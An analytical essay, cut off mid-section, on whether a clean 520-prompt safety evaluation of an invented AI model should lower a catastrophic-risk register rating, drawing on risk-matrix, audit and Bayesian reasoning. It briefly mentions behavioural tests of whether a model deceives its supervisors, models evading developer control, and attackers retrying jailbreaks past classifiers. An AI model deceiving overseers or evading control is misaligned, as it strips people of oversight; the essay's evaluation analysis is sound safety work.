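# Whether passing a narrow safety evaluation should lower a catastrophic-risk rating for an AI system

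## What is rated, what is tested and what counts as a pass

A catastrophic-risk rating records how likely an organisation thinks an AI system is to contribute to a disaster, and how bad the disaster would be. A narrow safety evaluation is a test of one capability, one safeguard or one behaviour under a limited set of conditions. For example, a tester might send a chatbot a few hundred requests for help with a weapon. The chatbot passes if it helps with none of them, and someone then has to decide whether to lower the rating.

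"Rating" and "pass" can each mean more than one thing, so two people can disagree about whether a pass should lower a rating simply because they define one of the words differently.

### The register entry

Organisations commonly keep their ratings in a risk register, a standing list with one row for each risk. The US standards institute NIST provides a template in its guidance *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025). It has columns for an identifier, a priority, a short description of the scenario, a category, the likelihood, the impact, a rating that combines likelihood with impact, the planned response and its cost, who is responsible for the risk, and a status. NIST wrote the template for cybersecurity, but Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) note in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* that a similar one would work for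 any type of risk.

The row is a summary. A longer document, the risk detail record, contains the assumptions behind it, its history, and the dates of the last and next assessments, so the row has no column for evidence. A test result can change the likelihood or the severity (which NIST calls "impact" and others call "consequence"), or it can go only into the detail record, leaving the row unchanged.

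Here is an invented entry, for an imaginary developer and an imaginary model:

- Risk: the model gives serious help to a biological attack
- Severity: 5 of 5
- Inherent likelihood: 4 of 5
- Controls: refusal training and a classifier that screens for misuse
- Residual likelihood: 2 of 5

Inherent risk is the risk before assessors count any controls, and the New Zealand Government's *Assess the impacts of risks happening* has them assume that none are in place. Residual risk is the risk that remains after they count the existing controls. A control may reduce the likelihood, the severity, both or neither. Under the New Zealand Government's *Find the final risk ratings*, assessors adjust the likelihood and severity levels accordingly and look up the new pair in the same table as before.

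For most organisations the inherent figure is somewhat hypothetical. NIST mostly works with "current risk" because an organisation will typically have taken at least small steps against a risk already. An AI developer is unusually well placed to estimate the inherent figure, since it can build a version of the model that does not refuse, switch the classifier off and observe the results. In the invented entry, the drop from 4 to 2 is the developer's judgement of how much the refusal training and the classifier reduce the risk.

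### From two levels to a band

To turn likelihood and severity into one rating, organisations use a matrix. The example in New Zealand Government's *Find the initial risk ratings* has five levels on each side and a coloured zone in every cell, from green (zone 1) to red (zone 4). The one in NZTA's *Risk matrix*, from New Zealand's transport agency, multiplies the two levels and reserves "extreme" for scores of 20 to 25. The invented entry comes out like this:

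| | Likelihood | Severity | NZTA score | New Zealand Government zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | 4 | 5 | 20 (extreme) | 4 (red) |
| Residual | 2 | 5 | 10 | 3 (orange) |
| Residual, one likelihood level lower | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 (orange) |

In the last row, suppose the model passes a test and the developer lowers the likelihood from 2 to 1. The score halves, but the zone stays orange because that matrix puts severe impact in zone 3 even when the likelihood is "almost never". Whether "the rating" fell therefore depends on which table the organisation adopted. The likelihood level itself may also stay the same after a pass, because an assessor may come to think the attack somewhat less probable, but not by enough to lower the likelihood a whole level.

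The scores also invite a mistake. NIST describes exposure as the product of likelihood and impact, which makes sense when both are real quantities. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do the calculation with real quantities for the misuse of AI. They write the expected yearly harm from an attack pathway $j$ (a pathway is one sequence of steps by which the catastrophe could come about) as

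$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_{\text{success},j} \times h_j,$$

where $N_j$ is the number of attempts in a year, $P_{\text{success},j}$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $h_j$ the harm from each success. A register has one likelihood level to stand in for both $N_j$ and $P_{\text{success},j}$, and the levels are ranks. So a score of 10 does not mean half the expected harm of a score of 20. Going from likelihood 4 to likelihood 2 might mean cutting the probability in half or cutting it by a factor of a thousand, and only the organisation's own definitions of its levels can settle which.

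Those definitions differ in kind as well as in number. VMIA's *Risk criteria examples* (2026), from the public insurer of the Australian state of Victoria, defines likelihood by the strength of the controls. "Unlikely", the second-lowest level, means that most controls are strong and there are few known gaps. "Rare", the lowest, means that all controls are strong and there are no known gaps. On a scale like that, moving the invented entry from 2 to 1 means claiming that all the controls the developer relies on, including the classifier and the refusal training, are strong and have no known gaps.

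Other scales define the levels by probability. Under the design rule in the New Zealand Government's *Using risk scales and matrices*, the lowest likelihood must be acceptable even for the highest impact, since otherwise any activity with a severe impact would exceed the organisation's appetite for risk, however improbable the harm. Rating the risk of mass casualties at level 1 is therefore a strong claim, because it means the probability is so small that the organisation would accept it even for an attack that kills a great many people.

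### What makes a risk catastrophic

Each organisation defines what a severity rating of 5 out of 5 means. For an ordinary government agency, it can mean serious damage to several of its own strategic objectives, which is far less harmful than a pandemic.

California has supplied a legal definition for AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives 1 January 2026 as the effective date of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in damage to property or loss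 of it. (A frontier model is one whose training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.) The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- it gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
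- it evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act has the same casualty and damage figures, according to Anterola and colleagues.

The statutory definition sets a minimum severity but doesn't quantify likelihood. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a one-in-ten chance or, arguably, one in ten thousand. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts a safety standard that defines risk by the probability of harm to people together with its severity. Under that standard, the statute settles the severity part of a rating and leaves the assessor to judge likelihood. The paper also finds that the safety practices now emerging at AI developers are often out of line with established risk management, so anyone who enters a developer's test result in a conventional risk register should expect some difficulty translating it.

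SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also has exclusions, including one for information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots). A prompt whose answer can be found in any library is therefore a poor test of catastrophic risk as California defines it, however the model responds.

The act requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it deploys a new frontier model. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that lowers a rating after a test may have to defend the change in public.

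### Could not, was blocked, did not

A model might produce nothing dangerous in a test for at least three different reasons, and testers have a type of evaluation for each.

In a capability evaluation, testers test whether the model can do the dangerous thing at all. They want the model at its most helpful, so ideally they use a version that never refuses. A pass means the model could not do the dangerous thing with the prompts and tools the testers tried.

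In a safeguard evaluation, testers leave the controls on and try to get the dangerous output. A pass means that a control blocked it, but the model itself may still be able to produce it.

A behavioural or alignment evaluation tests what a model does when it has both the ability and the opportunity to misbehave. For example, testers might give it a chance to deceive its supervisors and see whether it does. If the model passes, people usually say it "did not choose to" misbehave. This is shorthand and need not imply that the model has anything like a will.

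In a risk register, a capability evaluation mostly informs the inherent likelihood, while a safeguard evaluation mostly informs the gap between inherent and residual risk. A behavioural evaluation matters most for risks that come from the model itself, such as what California calls "evading the control of its frontier developer".

The case for keeping capability and safeguard results apart comes from Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, who call them "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation". They work through the four possible combinations:

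- If the model lacks the dangerous capability and also refuses reliably, it probably poses minimal risk, and the developer can likely even publish its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model).
- If it lacks the capability but refuses poorly, deployment may still be fine, though the developer needs better safeguards before it ships anything stronger.
- If it has the capability and refuses reliably, the developer may be able to offer restricted access through its own servers. It should not hand over the weights, and it has to guard them against theft.
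- If it has the capability and refuses poorly, the developer should not deploy it in any form without stronger safety measures.

Both kinds of result give only a lower bound on the danger, because testers cannot always draw out everything a model can do and attackers keep inventing jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

Refusal is hard to classify, because a model that declines a request due to its training can be described either as having a built-in control or as behaving well. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI, which Bowen and colleagues cite, treats refusal of dangerous requests as behaviour, under "propensity". For a risk register, it seems better to count refusal training as a control, because the developer added it to reduce a risk and an attacker with access to the weights can often remove it.

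Published results do not always make clear which kind of pass a model achieved. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta's disclosure about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from its Llama 3.1 model was a single sentence saying that the company had not detected meaningful uplift for malicious actors. A reader cannot tell from it whether the testers had the safeguards on. In Meta's cybersecurity tests, models that were supposedly running "without guardrails" still kept refusing. If a model refuses during a capability evaluation, its score drops even if it could have done the task, and the refusal can be mistaken for a reassuring lack of capability.

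The word "pass" can have opposite meanings. In some documents, a model "passes" a capability evaluation when it completes the dangerous task, which is the bad outcome. From here on, a pass always means a result that counts in favour of safety.

### 520 clean prompts

For its test, the imaginary developer sends the model 520 prompts that ask for help with a biological attack. The refusal training and the classifier both work as they would for an ordinary user. The model gives no harmful output on any of the prompts.

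This is a safeguard pass. It is equally consistent with a model that knows too little biology to be dangerous and one that knows a great deal but reliably declines to share it. These are the first and third of Bowen and colleagues' combinations, and the second model is much more dangerous than the first if someone steals the weights. The developer still has to decide what to do with the residual likelihood of 2.

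One answer is that a pass must count as evidence. If a dozen of the 520 prompts had produced usable instructions, the developer would presumably have raised the likelihood, and an assessor who would have raised it after a failure cannot treat a pass as uninformative. There is also a practical worry that if ratings in the register never fall when safeguards perform well, people have little reason to improve the safeguards or pay for testing them.

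A sceptic, however, can accept that the pass is evidence and still hold that it is too little to move a catastrophic rating. The entry covers every way in which the model might seriously help anyone attempting an attack, for as long as the model is in use. The test covered 520 prompts on one configuration, and attackers can ask something else. Rating the risk too low would also be much worse than rating it too high, since too high a rating wastes money and delays a product, while too low a rating at severity 5 may leave people unprotected against a mass-casualty attack. On this view, the result and its date belong in the risk detail record, and the row should not change.

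Another possible view is that a pass settles something other than the rating. Several AI developers have policies with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Whether a model has reached one is a yes-or-no question, and a clean capability evaluation may be good enough to answer it even if nobody changes the register. The 520 prompts could not answer it, because the safeguards were on. They might help the developer decide whether the safeguards required at a threshold work well enough for release, and the developer could make that decision and still leave the likelihood at 2.

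## How risk registers treat a control that passes its test

The imaginary developer set its residual likelihood of 2 before anyone sent the 520 prompts, based on its judgement of two controls, the refusal training and the classifier. Risk managers in government have a standard procedure for testing controls and updating the register afterwards. They wrote it for controls such as fire alarms and payroll approvals, but it also applies fairly well to a misuse classifier. After a pass, the rating usually stays the same because the assessor had already counted the control as working.

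### From control to residual rating

Officials in Australia and New Zealand follow nearly the same steps. They identify the control, judge its design, test its operation, rate its effectiveness and then set the residual rating.

VMIA's *Control Effectiveness Guide* (2021) defines a control as something the organisation is already doing to modify a risk. A planned measure is a "treatment" and becomes a control only once someone implements it. In the Department of Finance's *Element 5*, written for Australian federal officials, a measure counts as a control if it prevents or limits a cause of the risk, affects a consequence, or helps people detect that the event is happening. The classifier meets this definition, but the 520-prompt test mostly doesn't, because running the test doesn't change how dangerous the model is. A pass can change the developer's estimate of the risk, but the risk itself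 changes only if the developer then does something differently.

A control's design effectiveness is how well it would reduce the risk if it ran exactly as intended. Its operating effectiveness, a separate question, is whether it runs that way in practice. The Department of Finance gives the example of a policy that looks like a strong preventive control on paper but fails because business areas ignore it. Digital.govt.nz's *ICT Risk Management Guidance*, which New Zealand officials based on the international standard ISO 31000, tells assessors to ask how well the design fits the risk, whether staff apply the control consistently, and whether anyone can override it.

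For the classifier, the design questions include whether it would recognise a dangerous request that an attacker had split into harmless-looking parts, and whether it screens every way people can use the model. The operating questions include whether it was switched on for all traffic, at the intended sensitivity, for the whole period. The 520 prompts mainly test operation. On the day of the test, the two controls together stopped plain requests for help. A classifier with a serious design flaw could produce the same result if none of the prompts triggered the flaw.

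The 520 prompts also tested both controls at once. If the refusal training made the model decline every prompt, the classifier may never have had anything to catch, and the result would look the same with a broken classifier. To test the classifier separately, the developer would have to run the prompts on a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

The Department of Finance prefers that testers see the process or system working, since reading policy documents or interviewing staff offers limited assurance by itself. It recommends more formal methods for more severe risks. It lists "pressure testing", in which testers approach a fraud control as a fraudster would. AI developers call a similar method red-teaming. The department also warns that the absence of an incident doesn't prove that the controls work, so a year without a known biological attack would be poor evidence that the classifier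 works.

The assessor then rates the control. VMIA offers a three-level scale (effective, partially effective, ineffective) and a five-level scale, whose top level means that only review and monitoring remain. A control rates higher the more relevant, complete, reliable and timely it is, with "complete" meaning that it addresses most or all of the risk. A single run of 520 prompts without a failure is evidence mostly about reliability.

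The assessor sets the residual rating only after that, and it covers all the controls together. VMIA's sample register has an entry for a hospital that loses access to its building because of poor fire prevention. The smoke alarms are "fully effective", while the fire training and the property insurance are each "partially effective". The likelihood is "unlikely", the consequence "major" and the overall rating "medium". The alarms' rating is recorded in the effectiveness column and doesn't reduce the likelihood any further.

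The guides give more attention to controls that fall short in a test than to controls that do well. VMIA's *Design, implement and evaluate your controls*, a later version of the same guidance, recommends changing a control, stopping it or adding a treatment if testing shows that it falls short, but doesn't recommend lowering the risk rating if the control does well. Digital.govt.nz likewise has assessors ask what issues a review found and how those issues affect the control's effectiveness rating.

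### Credit already given

The Department of Finance guidance requires assessors to consider existing controls and their effectiveness when setting the current level of a risk. The residual rating is therefore already based on the assumption that the controls work to some degree. If a test confirms this, the rating should stay the same, because lowering it would count the same control twice. If the test shows that the controls don't work, the assessor has to stop counting them and raise the rating.

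A pass lowers the rating when the assessor had not yet credited the control, or had given it less credit than the test supports. The table applies this to the invented entry. Its figures are also invented, and are based on the assumption that the test settles whether the controls work.

| What the assessor had assumed | Likelihood before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
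| Both controls work | 2 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Both controls work, but only moderately well | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| The refusal training works; the classifier is too new to count | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither control counts until someone tests it | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The rating is 2 in every row after a pass, because the same controls are in place and the assessor now believes the same thing about them. The rows differ only in their starting ratings. In the bottom two rows, a failure doesn't change the rating because the assessor hadn't given the controls any credit.

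The imaginary developer is in the top row because it already gave credit for both controls when it rated the likelihood 2. If that judgement was correct, it should have expected a clean result on the 520 prompts, so the likelihood stays at 2.

In a real register it may be hard to tell which row applies, because people often set ratings by feel and don't record their assumptions. An assessor can usually be asked what the rating would become if the control failed its test. If it would rise, the current rating already includes credit for passing.

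NIST recommends that estimates of likelihood and impact account for planned controls as well as existing ones, so an assessor can give credit for a control that doesn't exist yet. If the developer had set its 2 while the classifier was still a plan, the 2 would already include that credit, and building the classifier and passing the test would not change it. NIST borrows two terms from COSO, a US body that publishes frameworks for internal control. "Target residual risk" is the amount of risk an organisation prefers to carry, given what its managers have done or will do about it, and "actual residual risk" is what remains after they have acted. A pass can justify lowering the actual figure towards the target, so the effect of a pass on the register depends on which figure it contains.

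There is a fair objection to all this. Nobody is certain that a control works, and a sensible assessor allows for the chance that it doesn't. Suppose the yearly probability of the catastrophe is $p_w$ if the controls work and $p_f$ if they fail, and the assessor's confidence that they work is $q$. The overall probability is

$$P = q\,p_w + (1 - q)\,p_f.$$

If $p_w$ is 1 in 10,000, $p_f$ is 1 in 100, and $q$ is 90%, then $P$ is about 1 in 900, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the controls don't work. A test that removed all doubt that they work would lower $P$ to 1 in 10,000, roughly an elevenfold drop. So a pass can matter even when the assessor already thought the control probably worked.

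I think the double-counting rule still holds if we state it more exactly: a pass can remove only the doubt that the assessor had included in the rating. If the developer's 2 stood for 1 in 10,000, on the assumption that the controls certainly worked, the rating included no doubt to remove. If it stood for 1 in 900, a pass could reduce the estimate, though 520 plain prompts wouldn't remove all the doubt and the level might not change.

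NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) gives an example in which the initial risk estimate already includes test results. A hospital system's assessors believe there is a 70% chance that a group of hackers will target them and, "based on internal testing and network scans", a 30% chance that the attack would succeed. Multiplying these gives a 21% chance of a successful attack, and with possible losses of $1.3 million to $2.5 million, the exposure is $273,000 to $525,000. If the hospital repeated the tests and got the same results, the 30% would stay the same. If it fixed some weaknesses and new tests supported 10%, the overall chance would fall to 7% and the exposure to $91,000 to $175,000. The 70% would stay the same in either case, because tests of the hospital's defences don't measure the hackers' intentions.

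### The formula, and how it goes wrong

Many organisations calculate residual risk with a formula:

$$\text{residual} = \text{inherent} \times (1 - \text{effectiveness}).$$

If a risk has an inherent score of 48 and its control is 75% effective, the residual score is 48 × 0.25 = 12. Some software vendors use subtraction instead. HighBond's *Assessing controls* gives the formula "Residual Risk = Inherent Risk – Control Effectiveness", which works only if effectiveness is in the same units as the risk. To get from 48 to 12 by subtraction, the control's effectiveness has to be 36 points.

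The formula makes double counting very easy. In NIST's register template, the assessment at the start of a second or later cycle is called "inherent", although it already reflects the responses the organisation adopted in the previous cycle. If someone uses last year's 12 as this year's inherent score and applies the 75% reduction again because the control passed its annual test, the score drops to 3. The year after that, it drops to 0.75, even though nothing has changed since the first year.

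The same thing can happen to the invented entry. Its score on the NZTA matrix fell from 20 to 10, which treats the two controls as 50% effective. If the developer counts the same controls twice by applying that 50% again after the pass, the score falls to 5, the same result as lowering the likelihood from 2 to 1.

Software can hide or prevent a mistaken reduction in a risk rating, depending on how it handles test results. According to iGrafx's *Test control effectiveness*, the controls linked to a risk reduce its inherent value to its residual value, while written control assessments are text records that don't affect the values. A favourable written assessment therefore doesn't change the rating. In a system that recalculates the residual score whenever someone raises a control's effectiveness figure, a pass could lower the rating without anyone deciding that it should.

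A worse mistake is to enter the test's pass rate as the control's effectiveness. The model passed on all 520 prompts, so the pass rate is 100%, and the formula gives 20 × (1 − 1) = 0. The register would then show no risk of the model seriously helping a biological attack.

The pass rate is the share of test prompts that the safeguards handled correctly. Effectiveness, as the formula uses it, is the share of the risk that the control removes. These can be very far apart because an attacker can try again. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and suppose for simplicity that each attempt is independent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts gets at least one through with probability

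$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%,$$

and with 500 attempts the figure is over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from what gets blocked, which helps them, and a developer can ban an account after a few suspicious requests, which helps the developer. Either way, a 99% pass rate is a long way from removing 99% of the risk from a determined person. It would be a better guide to the risk from someone who asks once and gives up.

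Another problem is that multiplying the failure rates of two controls can understate how often both fail. If the refusal training and the classifier each stop 90% of dangerous requests, multiplying gives 10% × 10% = 1%, but this is correct only if the requests that get past the refusal training are no harder for the classifier than any others. If the same disguised requests get past both, 10% get through. For layered defences, NIST recommends event trees, in which an analyst follows an attack from one defence to the next and gives a probability to each branch. The relevant failure rate for the classifier is its rate on requests that have already got past the refusal training, and the 520 prompts included no such requests.

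Even if the effectiveness figure is sound, the residual score may require a rating that the register's scale doesn't include. If the original score of 48 came from a likelihood of 6 and a severity of 8, and the control affects only likelihood, a residual score of 12 requires a likelihood of 1.5, which isn't on the scale.

### How auditors handle the same question

Financial auditors, who check whether a company's accounts contain a serious error, have formal rules for a control that passes its test. Under those rules, a pass often lowers a risk assessment. Auditors define inherent risk as how prone an item is to error, leaving aside the company's controls, and control risk as the risk that those controls will fail to prevent or catch the error. A complicated estimate of future losses has high inherent risk even in a company with excellent controls.

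The US standard AS 2301, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, requires auditors to assess control risk at the maximum unless they have enough evidence to support a lower assessment. To rely on a control, they need evidence that its design is effective and that it operated effectively throughout the period of reliance. A successful test can therefore move control risk below the maximum, but it doesn't change inherent risk, which is how error-prone the item would be without the control.

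This follows the same logic as the register but has a different starting point. Control risk corresponds roughly to (1 − effectiveness) in the formula, and an auditor with no test evidence sets it to its maximum, which gives the control no credit. This matches the bottom row of the table, where the likelihood starts at 4 and the pass lowers it to 2. The imaginary developer started at 2, so it had already counted the control's credit before the test and can't count it again after the pass.

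In practice the contrast is weaker. Auditors usually plan their work expecting certain controls to be effective, and the international standard ISA 330 then requires them to test those controls. If the tests go badly, they revise the plan and check more of the accounts directly. A good result mostly confirms their plan, as in the developer's case.

For catastrophic risks, though, the auditors' starting point gives the developer a reason to test its controls, because the entry stays at 4 until there is evidence for them. The developer also gets visible credit when they pass. This answers the complaint that developers are discouraged from testing if a pass never lowers a rating. The drawback is that a good safeguard doesn't affect the rating until it has been tested, which could delay a release for no benefit.

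Both standards also require auditors to examine the significant figures in the accounts directly, however well the controls performed. Under ISA 330, finding no errors in this direct check is not evidence that the controls are effective. The Department of Finance makes the same point about incidents. For risks they class as significant, auditors must test the controls again in the current period rather than rely on last year's test. A developer that followed the same rule would repeat its classifier test for each new model.

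An auditor who tests a payment control can draw a sample from the payments the company made that year. The imaginary developer has no list of future attacks to sample from, and attackers will choose their requests partly to avoid whatever the controls catch. Rules that suit a payment control may therefore give too much credit to a classifier.

### What the bands hide

Even when a pass should reduce the developer's estimate, a register with only a handful of levels can hide the change or exaggerate it.

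Suppose likelihood 2 covers yearly probabilities from 0.1% to 1%, and likelihood 1 covers everything below 0.1%. A strong test that lowers the estimate from 0.9% to 0.2% cuts it by more than three quarters but leaves the level at 2. A weak test that lowers the estimate from 0.11% to 0.09% barely changes it, yet the level drops to 1 and the NZTA score halves from 10 to 5. A reader who sees only the register would think that only the weak test had made a difference.

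Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) is the best-known critique of this kind of table. Cox showed that a matrix can assign the same rating to risks of very different sizes, a fault he called "range compression", and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. He estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

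The illustrative scale above can rank two risks in the reverse order of their expected deaths. Suppose likelihood 3 covers yearly chances of 1% to 10%. A risk with a 0.9% yearly chance of killing 100,000 people has likelihood 2 and severity 5, so it scores 10. A risk with a 2% yearly chance of killing 200 people has likelihood 3, and if its severity is 4, it scores 12. The first risk has 900 expected deaths a year and the second has 4.

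Cox found that risk matrices perform worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more harmful events are rarer. Decisions based on a matrix can then be worse than random. Catastrophic risks tend to fit this pattern, with high severity and low likelihood. A one-level change in the developer's likelihood rating for a mass-casualty attack is therefore nearly meaningless unless it is based on a probability estimate.

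Defenders of risk matrices can reply that the levels were never meant to track small changes. A board needs to know which risks deserve attention this year, and nobody can estimate the probability of an AI-assisted biological attack to two significant figures. That seems right to me, but it is also a reason not to change the level based on one narrow test. If the scale is too coarse to measure the effect of a pass, lowering the rating a whole level overstates what the test showed.

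The remedy is to record a probability range next to the likelihood level. NIST notes that a range is often more helpful, and probably more accurate, than a single figure, and that organisations often record ranges in the register. The developer might have believed before the test that the yearly probability lay between 0.1% and 0.9%, and afterwards between 0.1% and 0.6%. It could record the narrower range, the date and the configuration it tested, and leave the likelihood level at 2.

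A developer can also record the test result under the control instead of the risk. VMIA suggests a control library, a central list that gives each control's effectiveness and the date of its last test. The Australian Financial Security Authority, a federal agency described in the Department of Finance's case study, went further and scrapped its risk registers, which staff found complicated and repetitive. It replaced them with diagrams of each risk and profiles of its most important controls, whose owners must produce objective evidence that the controls work. In such a system, the developer would add the results from the 520 prompts to the profiles of the refusal training and the classifier. It could credit both controls there without claiming that an attack had become less likely.

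## How far a clean result should move the likelihood

To work out how much doubt a pass removes, the developer needs to know how likely a dangerous model would be to pass the test and how likely an acceptable one would be.

### Odds before and after the test

Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that the model is dangerous with its safeguards on, and $H_0$ the hypothesis that it is acceptable. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $H_1$ after a pass is

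$$P(H_1 \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid H_1)\,P(H_1)}{P(\text{pass})},$$

and the same holds for $H_0$. Dividing one by the other cancels $P(\text{pass})$:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid \text{pass})}{P(H_0 \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{pass} \mid H_0)}.$$

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the pass is not evidence either way, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the stronger the evidence for safety.

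If the developer's assessor is 90% confident that the controls work, as in the earlier illustration, the prior probability of danger is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

Bayes' rule also shows why it is incoherent to raise the estimate after a failure but never lower it after a pass. The prior has to equal the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by the chance of each result:

$$P(H_1) = P(\text{pass})\,P(H_1 \mid \text{pass}) + P(\text{fail})\,P(H_1 \mid \text{fail}).$$

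If a failure would raise the 10% likelihood, a pass has to lower it, or the average would not be 10%. An assessor who would raise the likelihood after a failure but leave it unchanged after a pass expects it to rise on average, and so should raise it before anyone runs the test.

A pass can lower the probability of danger only slightly. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the model will pass, and a failure would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 60%. A pass would then lower it only to 9.5%. An assessor who expects a pass can therefore be consistent in reacting strongly to a failure and hardly at all to a pass.

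### What zero out of 520 rules out

Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has caused no deaths so far. If each of $n$ independent patients has a probability $\pi$ of some complication, the chance of seeing none is $(1-\pi)^n$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets this equal to a small probability $\alpha$ and solves for $\pi$, which gives the upper confidence limit

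$$\pi_u = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

For a 95% limit, $\alpha$ is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to $3/n$, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero in more than 30 patients.

For the 520 clean prompts, the exact 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57%, or about one harmful output in 174 prompts. A model with a higher harm rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. At a rate of 0.57%, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful outputs.

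Analysts can easily misuse the limit as an estimate of the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that when analysts multiply several of these limits, the pessimism compounds well beyond the stated 5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that upper limits adopted out of caution can backfire in later decisions. It says it is "better to be candid than conservative" and recommends that analysts put what they already know into the prior and use the whole posterior distribution.

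The rule of three also assumes that the test would detect any harm that occurred. When a drug trial reports no serious adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for such effects. The developer can answer the question about numbers with 520, but how thoroughly it looked for harm matters more.

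### When a clean benchmark is strong evidence

The fullest treatment of the problem for AI comes from Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful output on a share $p_u$ of the test prompts, and an acceptable one on a smaller share $p_s$. If the prompts are independent, the likelihood ratio for a clean run of $n$ prompts is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

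If a dangerous model fails on $p_u$ = 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on $p_s$ = 0.05%, the dangerous model would pass a 520-prompt evaluation 59% of the time and the acceptable one 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, so a pass is weak evidence that the model is acceptable. It lowers the developer's probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 7.9%.

Kaur assumes these harm rates rather than measuring them. Published estimates for leading models are sparse, and Kaur calls the paper's anchors "defensible rather than authoritative". How far a clean result should move the likelihood depends heavily on the assumed rates, as a calculation for four different rates shows. In each row, the acceptable model has half the harm rate of the dangerous one.

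| Harm rate of a dangerous model | Chance that it passes all 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio of a pass | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.073 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 7.9% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 9.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 9.98% |

The top row is the best case for crediting a pass. If a dangerous model would produce harmful output on one plain prompt in a hundred, 520 clean responses are strong evidence of safety. Even a single harmful output would still favour safety, because a dangerous model should have produced about five. In the bottom rows, a pass provides almost no evidence either way.

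Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of a test as the largest factor by which a single result can move the odds within a fixed budget. For a benchmark, the most reassuring result is zero harmful outputs, so $\Lambda_0$ sets the ceiling. A developer can raise it by running more prompts or using a more sensitive scoring rule, but not by regrouping or reformatting the results afterwards. A more sensitive rule raises the ceiling because a judge that also flags borderline answers counts more events, which increases $p_u$.

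There is also a harm rate below which no affordable benchmark helps. Let $\tau$ be the likelihood ratio the developer needs, $N_{\max}$ the largest number of independent prompts it can run, and $r$ the ratio $p_s/p_u$. Setting $\Lambda_0$ equal to $\tau$ and solving for the harm rate gives approximately

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}.$$

With 100,000 prompts, $r$ = 0.5 and a modest target of halving the odds, $p_{\min}$ is about 1 in 72,000. For any harm rarer than that, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The paper doesn't claim that help with biological or chemical weapons is that rare, since nobody has good figures for those rates.

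The sample sizes for different claims, with $r$ = 0.5, come out as follows:

| Claim after a clean run | Rate 1% | Rate 0.1% | Rate 0.01% | Rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upper limit on the harm rate | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| Odds of danger halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A dangerous model passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
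| Odds of danger cut tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds of danger cut a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520, the same as the developer's test. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 items supports a tenfold cut in the odds, but at 0.1% it does not support even a halving. In that case, the developer can properly claim only the upper limit of one in 174.

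### Getting more from each prompt

These sample sizes apply to a yes-or-no count with one answer per prompt. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model that refuses a prompt once may produce something harmful on the thousandth try.

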